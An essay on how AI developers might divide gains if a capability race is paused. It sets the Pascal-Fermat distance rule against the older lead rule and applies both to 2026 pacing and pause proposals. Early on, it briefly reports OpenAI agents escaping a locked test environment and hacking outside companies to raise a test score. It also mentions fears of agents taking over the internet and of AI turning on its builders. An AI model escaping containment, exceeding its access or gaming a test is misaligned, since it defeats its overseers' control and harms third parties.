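# Dividing the gains when an AI race is paused: by remaining distance or by the lead already built

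## The question, and where pause agreements stand

An AI race is a contest among companies or countries to be the first to build an AI system with a given ability. Suppose two companies are racing to build a system that can do all the work of AI research without human help, and that getting there takes ten steps. When the first company has completed eight steps and the second has completed six, both decide that finishing at this speed is too dangerous, and they agree to stop. Neither has won, but the products they already sell and whatever a later, safer finish would bring are still worth a great deal of money, and the companies have to agree on how to divide it.

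Two rules are natural candidates for dividing the gains. Under the *distance rule*, each developer's share is its chance of winning had the race gone on, which depends on how far every developer still had to go. Under the *lead rule*, shares depend only on the progress each developer has already made. For the two companies, the distance rule uses the two and four steps remaining, while the lead rule uses the eight and six already taken, and the resulting shares are quite different. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out the distance rule in 1654 for gamblers whose game breaks off early. The Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli had published a form of the lead rule in 1494.

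The *milestone* is a capability level, and the first developer to reach it is assumed to win the race. *Remaining distance* is how much progress a developer still needs to reach the milestone, measured in time or in steps, where a *step* is one unit of progress. The *lead* is how far one developer is ahead of another when the race stops. A company that has taken eight steps to its rival's six has the same lead as one that has taken three to its rival's one, but it has much less remaining distance. The *pot* is the value that the developers divide when the race stops. A *pause* is an agreed halt to capability progress, while *pacing*, the word that the heads of the AI companies prefer, is an agreed slowdown.

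### From the July letter to the November delay

Until recently, few people in the industry had a reason to ask how to divide the gains if an AI race were paused. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that the campaign for a pause came mostly from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. In 2026 the companies became alarmed by their own models. In April Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revealed that an unreleased model had found and exploited security flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and it became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including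 the model-hosting firm Hugging Face, to score higher on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training.

A week after that disclosure, employees of the rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it when Nolan reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and the count later rose to 1,386. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

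The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to have one later. They cited competitive pressure on companies and countries as their reason for not acting alone.

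Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each does better still by defecting. The description fits, but it leaves out that two AI developers, unlike the textbook prisoners, are usually in different positions. The one in front gives up more by stopping, and the one behind may benefit considerably. Anthropic made this point about its own case, saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the remark at second hand.

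In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic asked on September 12 for an actual slowdown. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that he had seen from the Hugging Face incident what a group of misdirected agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided the companies used the time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend).

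His competitors agreed with him the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at half past twelve. At seven in the evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives these times and adds that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start without waiting for the government.

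Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the proposal came from Amodei, whose company was winning the race it now wanted to slow. A leader that slows down alone certainly loses ground, but if everyone slows together and keeps their place, the leader stays first. Rivals would therefore want to see the terms even if Amodei is sincere.

Anthropic then acted alone. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and was not prompted by an incident. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work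 to safety projects.

Assessments of how much a company gives up by waiting six weeks differ widely. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two assessments differ mainly because a company can delay one training run and carry on with the rest of its research.

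The two figures measure different things. Amodei compared the delay with the gap between competitors, while the forecasters estimated how much later the dangerous systems would arrive. Anyone dividing the gains would need to choose between such measures. Measured by the start date of the next big training run, Anthropic has fallen back six weeks. If the forecasters are roughly right, its remaining distance has hardly changed.

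In the same announcement, Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay. If kept up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland estimates, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. Amodei suggested a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures model on both versions and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car doing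 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judged that Anthropic was now offering to slow to 85 km/h.

### One company, several companies, or states

These events are easy to confuse because everyone involved talks about pacing. Amodei's September plan helps distinguish them because its three steps involve different parties.

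A company can take the first step by itself. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check what it is doing. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. The November delay and the 14-day wait are also steps of this kind. No counterparty has promised anything in return, so there is nothing to divide. The company bears the burden, and its competitors may get some of the benefit.

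In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The example of the two companies belongs here, since it involves an agreement between competitors. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is the main obstacle. Altman was less concerned, saying that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). However, the chief executives' endorsements of an essay in September do not bind the companies to one another or set a rate of progress.

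The third step is an agreement between states, above all the United States and China. Amodei wants one because, he argued, if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. According to ABC News, he ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country its deterrent.

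The comparison omits the choice between two kinds of cap. A cap can hold each side at its current number, which preserves the leader's lead, or set the same number for both, which eliminates it. Negotiators of an AI pause would face the same choice, and the principle "leave each side its deterrent" doesn't settle it.

All of this is about pacing. Amodei, the main advocate of slowing down, opposes an outright pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits of AI are large and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Lifland explains that the group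 believes getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows.

The disagreement matters for dividing the gains because a slowdown and a pause treat a lead differently. If every developer slows down in the same proportion, their order stays the same and each keeps roughly the same chance of finishing first. The eventual winner collects the gains, so the companies don't need a formula for dividing them. A pause stops anyone from finishing, temporarily or permanently, and so removes the only mechanism that would have rewarded the leading company.

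### What the plans say about the gains

None of these proposals, including the July letter, has a rule for dividing the gains. The three steps of the September plan are evaluators, coordination among democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments. The five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation in November are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. In a sentence quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic said that a credible pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". That list also omits how to divide the gains. No published proposal seems to use the distance rule, so applying it to AI developers extends the old mathematics rather than summarizing anyone's policy.

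The closest thing to a distributive promise is one sentence in the September essay, in which Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That promise is reasonable for an even slowdown, at least among the companies that take part, but its meaning is less clear for a pause. In the earlier example, the first company is two steps from the milestone when everyone stops. One could say it keeps its advantage if it keeps its better products and the customers who pay for them, which is close to the lead rule. Its shareholders might answer that their main asset was a good chance of winning the whole race, and that they want to be paid for that chance, as they would be under the distance rule. The second company, four steps away, also had a chance of winning, and comparing the two companies'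 sales on the day of the pause would not show how large that chance was.

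## How Pascal and Fermat divide an interrupted game

People had been arguing about unfinished games for at least 160 years before Pascal and Fermat solved the problem. Pacioli's *Summa de Arithmetica Geometria Proportioni et Proportionalita* (1494) describes a ball game in which each goal counts 10 and the first side to reach 60 takes a pot of 10 ducats. An accident stops play when one side has 50 and the other 20. Pacioli had come across various opinions on how to split the money and thought them all incoherent. He proposed dividing it in proportion to the score. The two sides have 70 points between them, so the one with 50 gets 50/70 of the pot, or 7 1/7 ducats, and the one with 20 gets 2 6/7.

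Pacioli compared the sides to partners in a trading company, who share the profit in proportion to the capital each has put in. He also applied the rule to races on foot or on horseback, with the prize divided according to the miles each racer has covered. This is the oldest form of the lead rule, and it doesn't depend on where the finish is. At 50 to 20, the leading side needs one more goal and the other needs four, but the split would be the same if they were playing to 600.

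The mathematician Tartaglia, in *La Prima Parte del General Trattato di Numeri, et Misure* (1556), pointed out that if play stops after a single goal, at 10 to 0, the side that scored takes the whole pot, although it still has five goals to go. He thought this completely unreasonable and proposed measuring the lead against the length of the game. If each side has staked 22 ducats and the score is 50 to 30, the lead of 20 is a third of the 60 needed to win. The leader takes back its own stake and a third of its opponent's, 29 1/3 ducats out of 44. This fixes the single-goal case, but it gives a two-goal lead the same value at 20 to 0 as at 50 to 30, when the leader is one goal from winning. Tartaglia did not insist on his solution. He thought the question was more for a judge than for arithmetic, and expected people to find grounds to litigate any answer.

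The physician Cardano had already come closer in *Practica arithmetice et mensurandi singularis* (1539). In his example of a game to 13, Pacioli's rule gives the leader three-quarters of the pot at 3 to 1, with most of the game still ahead. At 12 to 9, when the leader is one point from victory, it gives only four-sevenths, which Cardano called absurd. He concluded that a fair division depends only on each player's distance to the end. Pascal and Fermat later used the same principle, but Cardano turned it into the wrong formula. He assigned a player who needs one, two or three more points a difficulty of 1, 3 or 6, the sum of the whole numbers up to the points needed, and divided the pot in inverse proportion to the difficulties. When the leader needs one point and the opponent three, this formula gives the leader 6/7 of the pot, but the leader's chance of winning is 7/8.

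### Counting the rounds that could remain

A gambler, the Chevalier de Méré, put the problem to Pascal. In 1654 Pascal and Fermat solved it in two different ways in the letters translated as *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*. They assumed that each player has an even chance of winning every round. Later work, such as Jacobs's *Urns & Tubes* (2021), drops this assumption.

Fermat counted the ways the remaining rounds could turn out. If the leader needs two more rounds and the opponent needs three, four more rounds will always decide the game, because if the leader wins fewer than two of them, the opponent wins at least three. Each round has two possible winners, so there are 16 equally likely outcomes. The leader wins at least two rounds in 11 of them (six with exactly two wins, four with three and one with four), and the opponent wins at least three in the other 5, so they should split the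 pot 11 to 5 in the leader's favor.

Pascal showed this to the mathematician Gilles de Roberval, who objected that the players might never play four rounds. If the leader wins the next two, the game is over, and Roberval did not see how a just division could depend on rounds that would not take place. Pascal replied that the extra rounds make no difference to either player. A leader who has won the two he needs can safely agree to play two more, since an opponent who needs three can no longer catch up. So a division that is fair when the players must play all four rounds is also fair in the real game.

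Fermat added in September that the imaginary rounds are only a convenience for giving all the fractions the same denominator. He showed that one can instead add up the chances of winning in exactly one round, exactly two and so on. Here the leader wins after exactly two rounds with probability 1/4, after exactly three with probability 2/8 and after exactly four with probability 3/16. The total is again 11/16.

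### Working backwards from the end

Pascal knew the counting method but found it too laborious. In a letter of July 29 he offered a shorter one, which starts from positions whose value is obvious. In his example, two gamblers have each put in 32 pistoles (gold coins of the time), and the first to win three rounds takes all 64.

Suppose they stop at 2 to 1. If the leader won the next round, he would have 64 pistoles. If he lost, the score would be 2 to 2 and each player would take back his 32. The leader is therefore sure of 32, and the other 32 depends on an even chance, so the players halve it. The leader gets 48 and his opponent gets 16.

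The value of a 2–0 lead follows from this. If the leader wins the next round, he again gets all 64. If he loses, the score is 2–1, where his share is 48. He therefore takes 48 plus half of the remaining 16, which gives him 56 and his opponent 8. At 1–0, a win leads to the position worth 56 and a loss to a tie worth 32. The leader takes 32 plus half of the difference of 24, which gives him 44 and his opponent 20. This matches Fermat's count for a leader who needs two more rounds and an opponent who needs three, since 44/64 equals 11/16. Pascal wrote to Fermat that their answers agreed.

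In modern notation, let v(a, b) be the share of a player who needs *a* more rounds when the opponent needs *b*. Then

v(a, b) = ½ v(a − 1, b) + ½ v(a, b − 1),

with v(0, b) = 1 and v(a, 0) = 0, because a player who needs no more rounds has won. A player's share is always the average of what it would be after winning the next round and after losing it. The score does not appear in the equation at all.

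### The general formula

With many rounds left, this procedure becomes a long chain of averages. Pascal, in *The Arithmetic Triangle*, a treatise that he had printed in 1654, found a way to get the answer in one step. Let n = a + b − 1, the largest number of rounds that can remain, and let C(n, k) be the number of ways to win exactly *k* rounds out of *n*. The share of the player who needs *a* rounds is

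[C(n, a) + C(n, a + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ.

This is Fermat's count for any pair of distances. The numbers C(n, k) are the entries of what is now called Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. So a player who has the triangle only needs to add up part of a row.

In one of Pascal's examples, one player needs two more games and the other needs four. The two AI companies that stop after eight and six of ten steps have the same distances left. Here *n* is 5, and there are 10, 10, 5 and 1 ways to win two, three, four and five of the five rounds. The company in front therefore wins in 26 of the 32 possible outcomes, so it gets 13/16 of the pot, or 81.3%, and its rival gets 18.7%. Under the lead rule they would get 57.1% and 42.9%. If the pot were $100 billion, the choice between the rules would move about $24 billion from one company to the other.

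The four rules give a leader the following shares when a game to ten breaks off, assuming equal stakes:

| Score | Rounds still needed | Pacioli | Tartaglia | Cardano | Fermat and Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 9 and 10 | 100% | 55% | 55% | 59.3% |
| 3–1 | 7 and 9 | 75% | 60% | 61.6% | 69.6% |
| 8–6 | 2 and 4 | 57.1% | 60% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| 9–8 | 1 and 2 | 52.9% | 55% | 75% | 75% |

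Pacioli's rule favors the leader most when the game has barely started. Tartaglia's rule gives the leader the same share at 3–1 and 8–6 because the lead is two rounds in both. Cardano's rule comes fairly close to the true chances and happens to be exactly right at 9–8.

### What a one-step lead is worth

The formula also shows how much the value of a lead depends on when the race stops. For a leader who is a single step ahead, the share is:

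| Leader needs | Opponent needs | Leader's share | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| 10 | 11 | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 50 | 51 | 54.0% | 54.0% |

A one-step lead entitles the leader to three-quarters of the stakes when one more step would win, but to only slightly more than half when fifty steps remain. Two AI companies one step apart would therefore have good reason to argue about how far away the milestone is, even if they agreed on who was ahead and by how much.

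The last column comes from a shortcut that works well unless the race is almost over. The number of rounds that the leader wins out of *n* has an average of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2, and for large *n* it follows the bell-shaped normal distribution closely. The leader's share is then approximately

Φ((b − a) / √(a + b − 1)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For the companies that need two and four steps, this is Φ(2/√5), or 81.4%, against an exact 81.3%.

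The fraction divides the lead, b − a, by the square root of the number of rounds that could remain, so a lead has to grow with that square root to keep its value. A one-step lead is worth 75% of the pot with two rounds left, but with a hundred left, the lead has to be about seven steps to be worth as much.

### Two ways to misread the rule

A company that is one step from winning, with its rival two steps away, has a 3/4 chance of winning, because the rival has to win two rounds in a row. Pascal and Fermat would therefore give it 3/4 of the pot. Dividing the pot in inverse proportion to remaining distance would give it twice as much as its rival, or 2/3 of the pot.

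The error gets worse as the distances grow. The Dutch mathematician Huygens, in *De Rationciniis in Ludo Aleae* (1657), noted that needing two points against an opponent's four is better than needing one against two. The ratio is the same, but the share rises from 3/4 to 13/16. With needs of ten and twenty, it is about 97%, because the player behind would have to win at least twenty of the next twenty-nine rounds. That is much less likely than winning two out of two, as in the one-against-two case. Counting each step as two half-steps would therefore change the shares.

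The other misreading is that past wins do not affect the division. Pascal invites it when he writes that the division should have regard only to the games still to win and not to those already won, but he was comparing games of different lengths. A player who leads 1–0 in a game to two is in the same position as one who leads 11–10 in a game to twelve, since both need one more win and their opponents need two. The ten extra wins on each side make no difference only because the target is also ten higher.

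When AI companies race to the same milestone, each step a company completes leaves it one fewer to go. If the second company in the example had completed seven steps instead of six before the pause, its share would be 5/16 instead of 3/16. Under the distance rule, past progress affects a company's share only by reducing the number of steps it has left.

The order of play does not affect the division, so at 8–6 the leader gets the same share whether it was ahead all the way or came from behind last month. The size of the lead does not determine the shares by itself either, since a two-step lead is worth 69.6% of the pot at 3–1 and 81.3% at 8–6.

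### Why they thought the split was fair

Pascal thought that players no longer own the money they have put into a game, so winning rounds does not entitle a player to a matching part of it. In exchange for his money, each player has received a right to expect whatever chance may bring him under the agreed conditions. The players entered the game voluntarily and may leave it voluntarily, each giving up his right for a definite sum. The settlement is just if every player is indifferent between taking his sum and playing on.

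The halving procedure then needs only two principles. A player is entitled to any money he would receive whether he won or lost the next round, and the two players split equally any money that each has an equal chance of receiving.

Huygens tried to prove the second principle from the idea that a chance is worth the sum with which one could obtain the same chance in a fair game. Pascal's leader at 2–1, for example, has an even chance of 64 pistoles or 32. Someone with 48 pistoles can obtain the same chance by staking them against another person's 48, on the understanding that the winner will give the loser 32. If he wins, he collects 96, pays out 32 and keeps 64; if he loses, he receives 32. The wager is fair because both sides stake the same amount on the same terms, so the leader's chance is worth 48 pistoles. In general, an even chance of *a* or *b* is worth (a + b)/2. Huygens notes that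 an outsider could therefore reasonably pay three-quarters of the pot to take over the leader's place.

This argument does not depend on who owns the money in the pot or who deserves it. It is a way to price a place in the game, and people soon used the same reasoning in business. *Ethics and Finance* (Johnson, 2018) describes how Jan de Witt priced life annuities in 1671 by asking what one could get for the same chances through equitable contracts.

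*Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) gives a modern version of the interrupted game. Alexa has lost the first match of a best-of-three contest for $100, so her fair share is $25. Someone with $25 could bet it at even odds on Alexa to win the next match and, if she did, bet the $50 on her to win the last one. The bettor would end up with $100 if Alexa won the contest and nothing if she lost. Anyone who regrets settling can therefore buy the gamble back, as long as the matches go ahead and somebody will take the bets. An AI company that had accepted its share could not do this, because hardly anyone could cover a bet of that size, and after a permanent stop there would be no result to bet on.

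Pascal and Huygens both assume that a certain 48 pistoles is worth the same as an even chance of 64 or 32. They also assume that the players have agreed to stop. Cardano had earlier considered games that one player breaks off without agreement. He wrote that if the player in front quits, they divide the pot equally, and if the player behind quits, he loses everything. Under that rule, a front-runner that quit an AI race would get nothing extra for its lead.

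Peters (2010) observes in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* that how to divide the pot is a moral question before it is a mathematical one. People could also think it fair to give everything to the player who is ahead, return the stakes or split the pot equally. Pascal could argue for his answer from the terms the gamblers had accepted. They had put up equal stakes, they knew how many rounds it took to win, and the winner was to have everything. AI companies have not put equal stakes into a common pot, and they have never agreed on a finishing line or on what the winner would get.

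## Deciding what is divided, and whether the race is over or suspended

Pascal's gamblers had 64 pistoles on the table, and stopping the game did not change that sum. The main prize in an AI race, by contrast, is what the winner would gain from reaching the milestone, so nobody gets it if nobody reaches the milestone. Two developers that agree to stop therefore have to decide what they are dividing before they can argue about percentages. The answer depends partly on whether they expect to start again.

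### Four candidates for the pot

Of the gains that might be divided, revenue from existing models is the closest to being available already. Developers could keep selling their current models during a pause on building more capable ones, and those sales might even become more profitable. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post in favor of a US-China limit on new data centres, argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what today's models can do, while the cost of racing keeps compounding. According to the post, if all the developers slow down together, revenue catches up with capability, investment falls and all of them are better off. The post gives no figures for these gains and predicts that a slowdown would set off a fall in the stock market.

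Dividing only the extra money that the pause brings in, such as savings on cancelled training runs, is easier to justify than pooling and dividing all revenue. Suppose the leader in the earlier example sells $60 billion worth of AI services a year and the rival sells $40 billion. If they pooled their revenue, the distance rule would give the leader $81.25 billion. The rival would have to hand over $21.25 billion, more than half of its sales, although it would have had many of those customers without any agreement. To calculate the extra money, however, the companies would have to agree on what each would have earned and spent if the race had continued.

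Computing capacity is easier to count. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which proposes a partnership of mid-sized powers, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. If the United States and China shared their combined 90% equally, the United States would give up two-fifths of its capacity and China would triple its own. The two countries could do this without shipping hardware, by assigning each other computing time or dividing the permits for new chips.

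Dividing computing capacity is a problem because developers also use it to race. A follower that receives chips as its share can use them to train larger models when the race resumes. The share would then change the chances of winning that it was meant to reflect.

A third possibility is for the developers to agree to finish the work in a joint company once it is safe to continue. The shares from 1654 convert directly into stock, so the leader would get 26 of every 32 shares and its rival 6. The developers don't need to know what the pot is worth when they sign, since the value of their shares will depend on the value of the company. However, 6 shares out of 32 would give the rival very little say in how the company is run.

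The developers could stay separate under a contract that gave each a fixed share of the milestone's eventual value, paid by whoever reaches it. The leader would receive 81.25% even if its rival finished first. This would remove much of the reason to hurry, but the rival might see little point in finishing, since it would do the work and keep only 18.75%. The payment would also come due just when the winner had become powerful enough to refuse it.

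### An ended race and a suspended race

A *suspended race* resumes later from the positions the developers recorded when they stopped, while an *ended race* never resumes. Pascal and Fermat's rule is for an ended race, since their gamblers divide the money and never resume the game.

If an AI race ends for good, rights over the milestone's value are worthless, and so are shares in a company whose purpose was to reach it. The developers are left with their current revenue, their computing capacity and whatever they save by not racing. They can still use the distance rule to set percentages, but the amount to divide is much smaller than the prize they were racing for. The follower could reasonably ask why its chance of winning a prize that no longer exists should determine its share of current revenue.

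When a race is suspended, the prize can still be won, and each side keeps its chance of winning it. A leader that needed two more steps when its rival needed four still has an 81.25% chance of winning if both resume where they stopped. Also paying the leader 81.25% of the prize's value in cash would compensate it twice for the same lead.

The developers then only have to settle the gains and costs of the pause itself. One cost is delay. If a pause delays a $100 billion prize by five years, then at an interest rate of 5% the prize is worth about $78 billion when the pause begins. The delay reduces the value of the leader's chance of winning by $17.6 billion and the follower's by $4.1 billion. Both lose the same proportion, so neither gains at the other's expense.

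When developers sign, they may not know whether they are ending the race or suspending it. The others could pay the leader a yearly sum for as long as the race is paused, instead of buying out its chance of winning all at once. If they prefer a single payment, the contract needs to require the leader to return the money when the race resumes.

### When positions shift during the pause

The developers' relative positions will probably change at least slightly during a pause. The follower might hire some of the leader's researchers or learn from its published work, and forecasters disagree about how quickly followers catch up. A developer that loses ground has a claim to the difference between its chance of winning when the race stopped and its chance when it resumes.

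Suppose the follower gains one step. The leader still needs two steps, but its rival now needs three instead of four, so the leader's chance falls from 81.25% to 68.75%. Its claim is 12.5% of the pot, or $12.5 billion if the pot is $100 billion. Other changes in position lead to different claims:

| Progress during the pause | Steps needed at the restart | Leader's chance | Who has a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
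| None | 2 and 4 | 81.25% | Nobody |
| Follower gains one step | 2 and 3 | 68.75% | Leader, 12.5% |
| Follower gains two steps | 2 and 2 | 50% | Leader, 31.25% |
| Each gains one step | 1 and 3 | 87.5% | Follower, 6.25% |

In the last row the leader is still two steps ahead, but the same lead is worth more this close to the milestone, so the follower is worse off. An agreement that promised only to preserve the lead would therefore not preserve each side's chances.

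In an open race, the follower could fairly say that it worked for the step it gained and owes nobody anything for it, because the leader was free to work just as hard. That argument is weaker during a pause, because the follower gained its step while the leader was bound by a promise to stand still.

A follower that has not yet won anything may be unable to pay $12.5 billion, but it can promise part of the prize if it wins. After gaining one step it has a 31.25% chance of winning, so it would have to promise 40% of the prize, since 40% of 31.25% is 12.5%. That promise brings the leader's expected share back to 81.25%.

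The developers could also try to correct the positions directly, for example by letting the leader take one step before the follower may move. This would overcompensate the leader. It would then need one more step while its rival needed three, giving it an 87.5% chance of winning, higher than when the race stopped.

### What the existing proposals divide

The strictest published plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The agreement would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² operations and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. Training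 DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would prevent a follower from repeating even that run to catch up.

Companies could continue using and selling the AI they already have. Each would presumably keep its own revenue, and the developer with the best products when training stopped would probably earn the most. This amounts to the lead rule, although nobody has written it down as a rule.

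The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Other countries could receive security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, and accept this because they think racing is more dangerous. The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. The race would formally be suspended, but a shareholder with a ten-year horizon would probably treat it as over.

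A joint laboratory would divide things quite differently. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the new laboratory to keep it ahead of everyone else. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions.

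The two countries don't need to divide the model, because it is software and one country's copy takes nothing away from the other's. But the chips that run it are limited, and a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival could run only a tiny fraction as many copies. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to have roughly equal shares of *inference compute*, the computing power for running models rather than training them.

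The distance rule and the lead rule would each produce an equal split only if the two sides were already level. Goldstein and Salib want an equal split to preserve the balance of power. In their view, coming second could mean annihilation, and a country that is falling behind may attack before it is too late. The leader would give up its better chance of winning to avoid the risk of war.

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and keep nearly all existing ones in data centres that both can inspect. They would set a common ceiling on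 AI capability and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. The post calls this an "enforced tie" that favors China because China is currently behind.

Developers would also have to publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that one aim is to let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier. In the two-company example, the leader's chance of winning falls from 81.25% to 50% if the follower catches up. If ten developers are tied at the frontier, each has a 10% chance. The leading companies would have a large claim under the compensation rule, but the terms Astral Codex Ten describes include no payment to them.

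If the deal breaks down, Plan A has the parties destroy the data centres built since it began, so that the race returns to something like its earlier state. This would remove the added computing power, but published algorithms would remain available. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised this problem, saying that Anthropic might have been able to build superintelligence before the deal, and that dozens of laboratories might be able to after its collapse. One of the scenario's authors had already rejected the same commenter's suggestion that the pause would use up America's lead, arguing that by 2040 new technology would make everyone confident that there was no secret project. That reply addresses cheating, but the lead could disappear even if everyone kept to the agreement.

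Plan A divides the right to grow more explicitly than anything else. Countries cap their production of robots and computing power and sell permits under the cap, and the proceeds fund a dividend for citizens. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a US cap of 80 million robots in 2032, with permits costing around $200,000 per robot. At that price, permits for the whole cap would be worth $16 trillion.

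The reviewer expects the caps to be the hardest part to negotiate because there is no obvious number for both sides to agree on. Limits per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. This is the same dispute as the one over the lead rule, but with China ahead.

Other countries would get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth that AI later produces. The scenario also includes an auction to decide who gets how many galaxies. These are rights to the value that would come from reaching the milestone, so they would be worth little if the pause became permanent.

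### Whether Plan A avoids the bargaining problem

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that fear of a common danger does not settle which rival should keep the lead or how to distribute the gains from a slowdown. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the terms most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspectors can show that each side is keeping its promises, but Friedman argues that this won't help if one side finds the distribution of benefits unacceptable.

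One of Plan A's authors answered a similar critique in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*. The team had debated how much structure to impose and left most of it open. Beyond open research and the ability to destroy each other's computing capacity, countries would have to "muddle through" case by case. The author considered even this a significant improvement and invited critics to propose something better, but largely conceded that the plan has no rule for dividing the gains.

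A defender of the plan gave a better answer to why China would sign in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. He or she argued that China has too little computing power to win, and that its leaders could lose power or even their lives if the United States built superintelligence first, so a tie would be much better for them. Friedman doubts that China's leaders see it this way. They might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an arrangement that exposes their research and limits their military.

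The case for the United States to agree depends on what winning would bring. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their builders, and that a president could use superintelligence to end American democracy. If that is right, the American lead is worth much less than it appears. Astral Codex Ten adds that powerful AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. Both arguments suggest that the two countries could do better by agreeing than by racing, but they support a 50–50 division as much as an 80–20 one.

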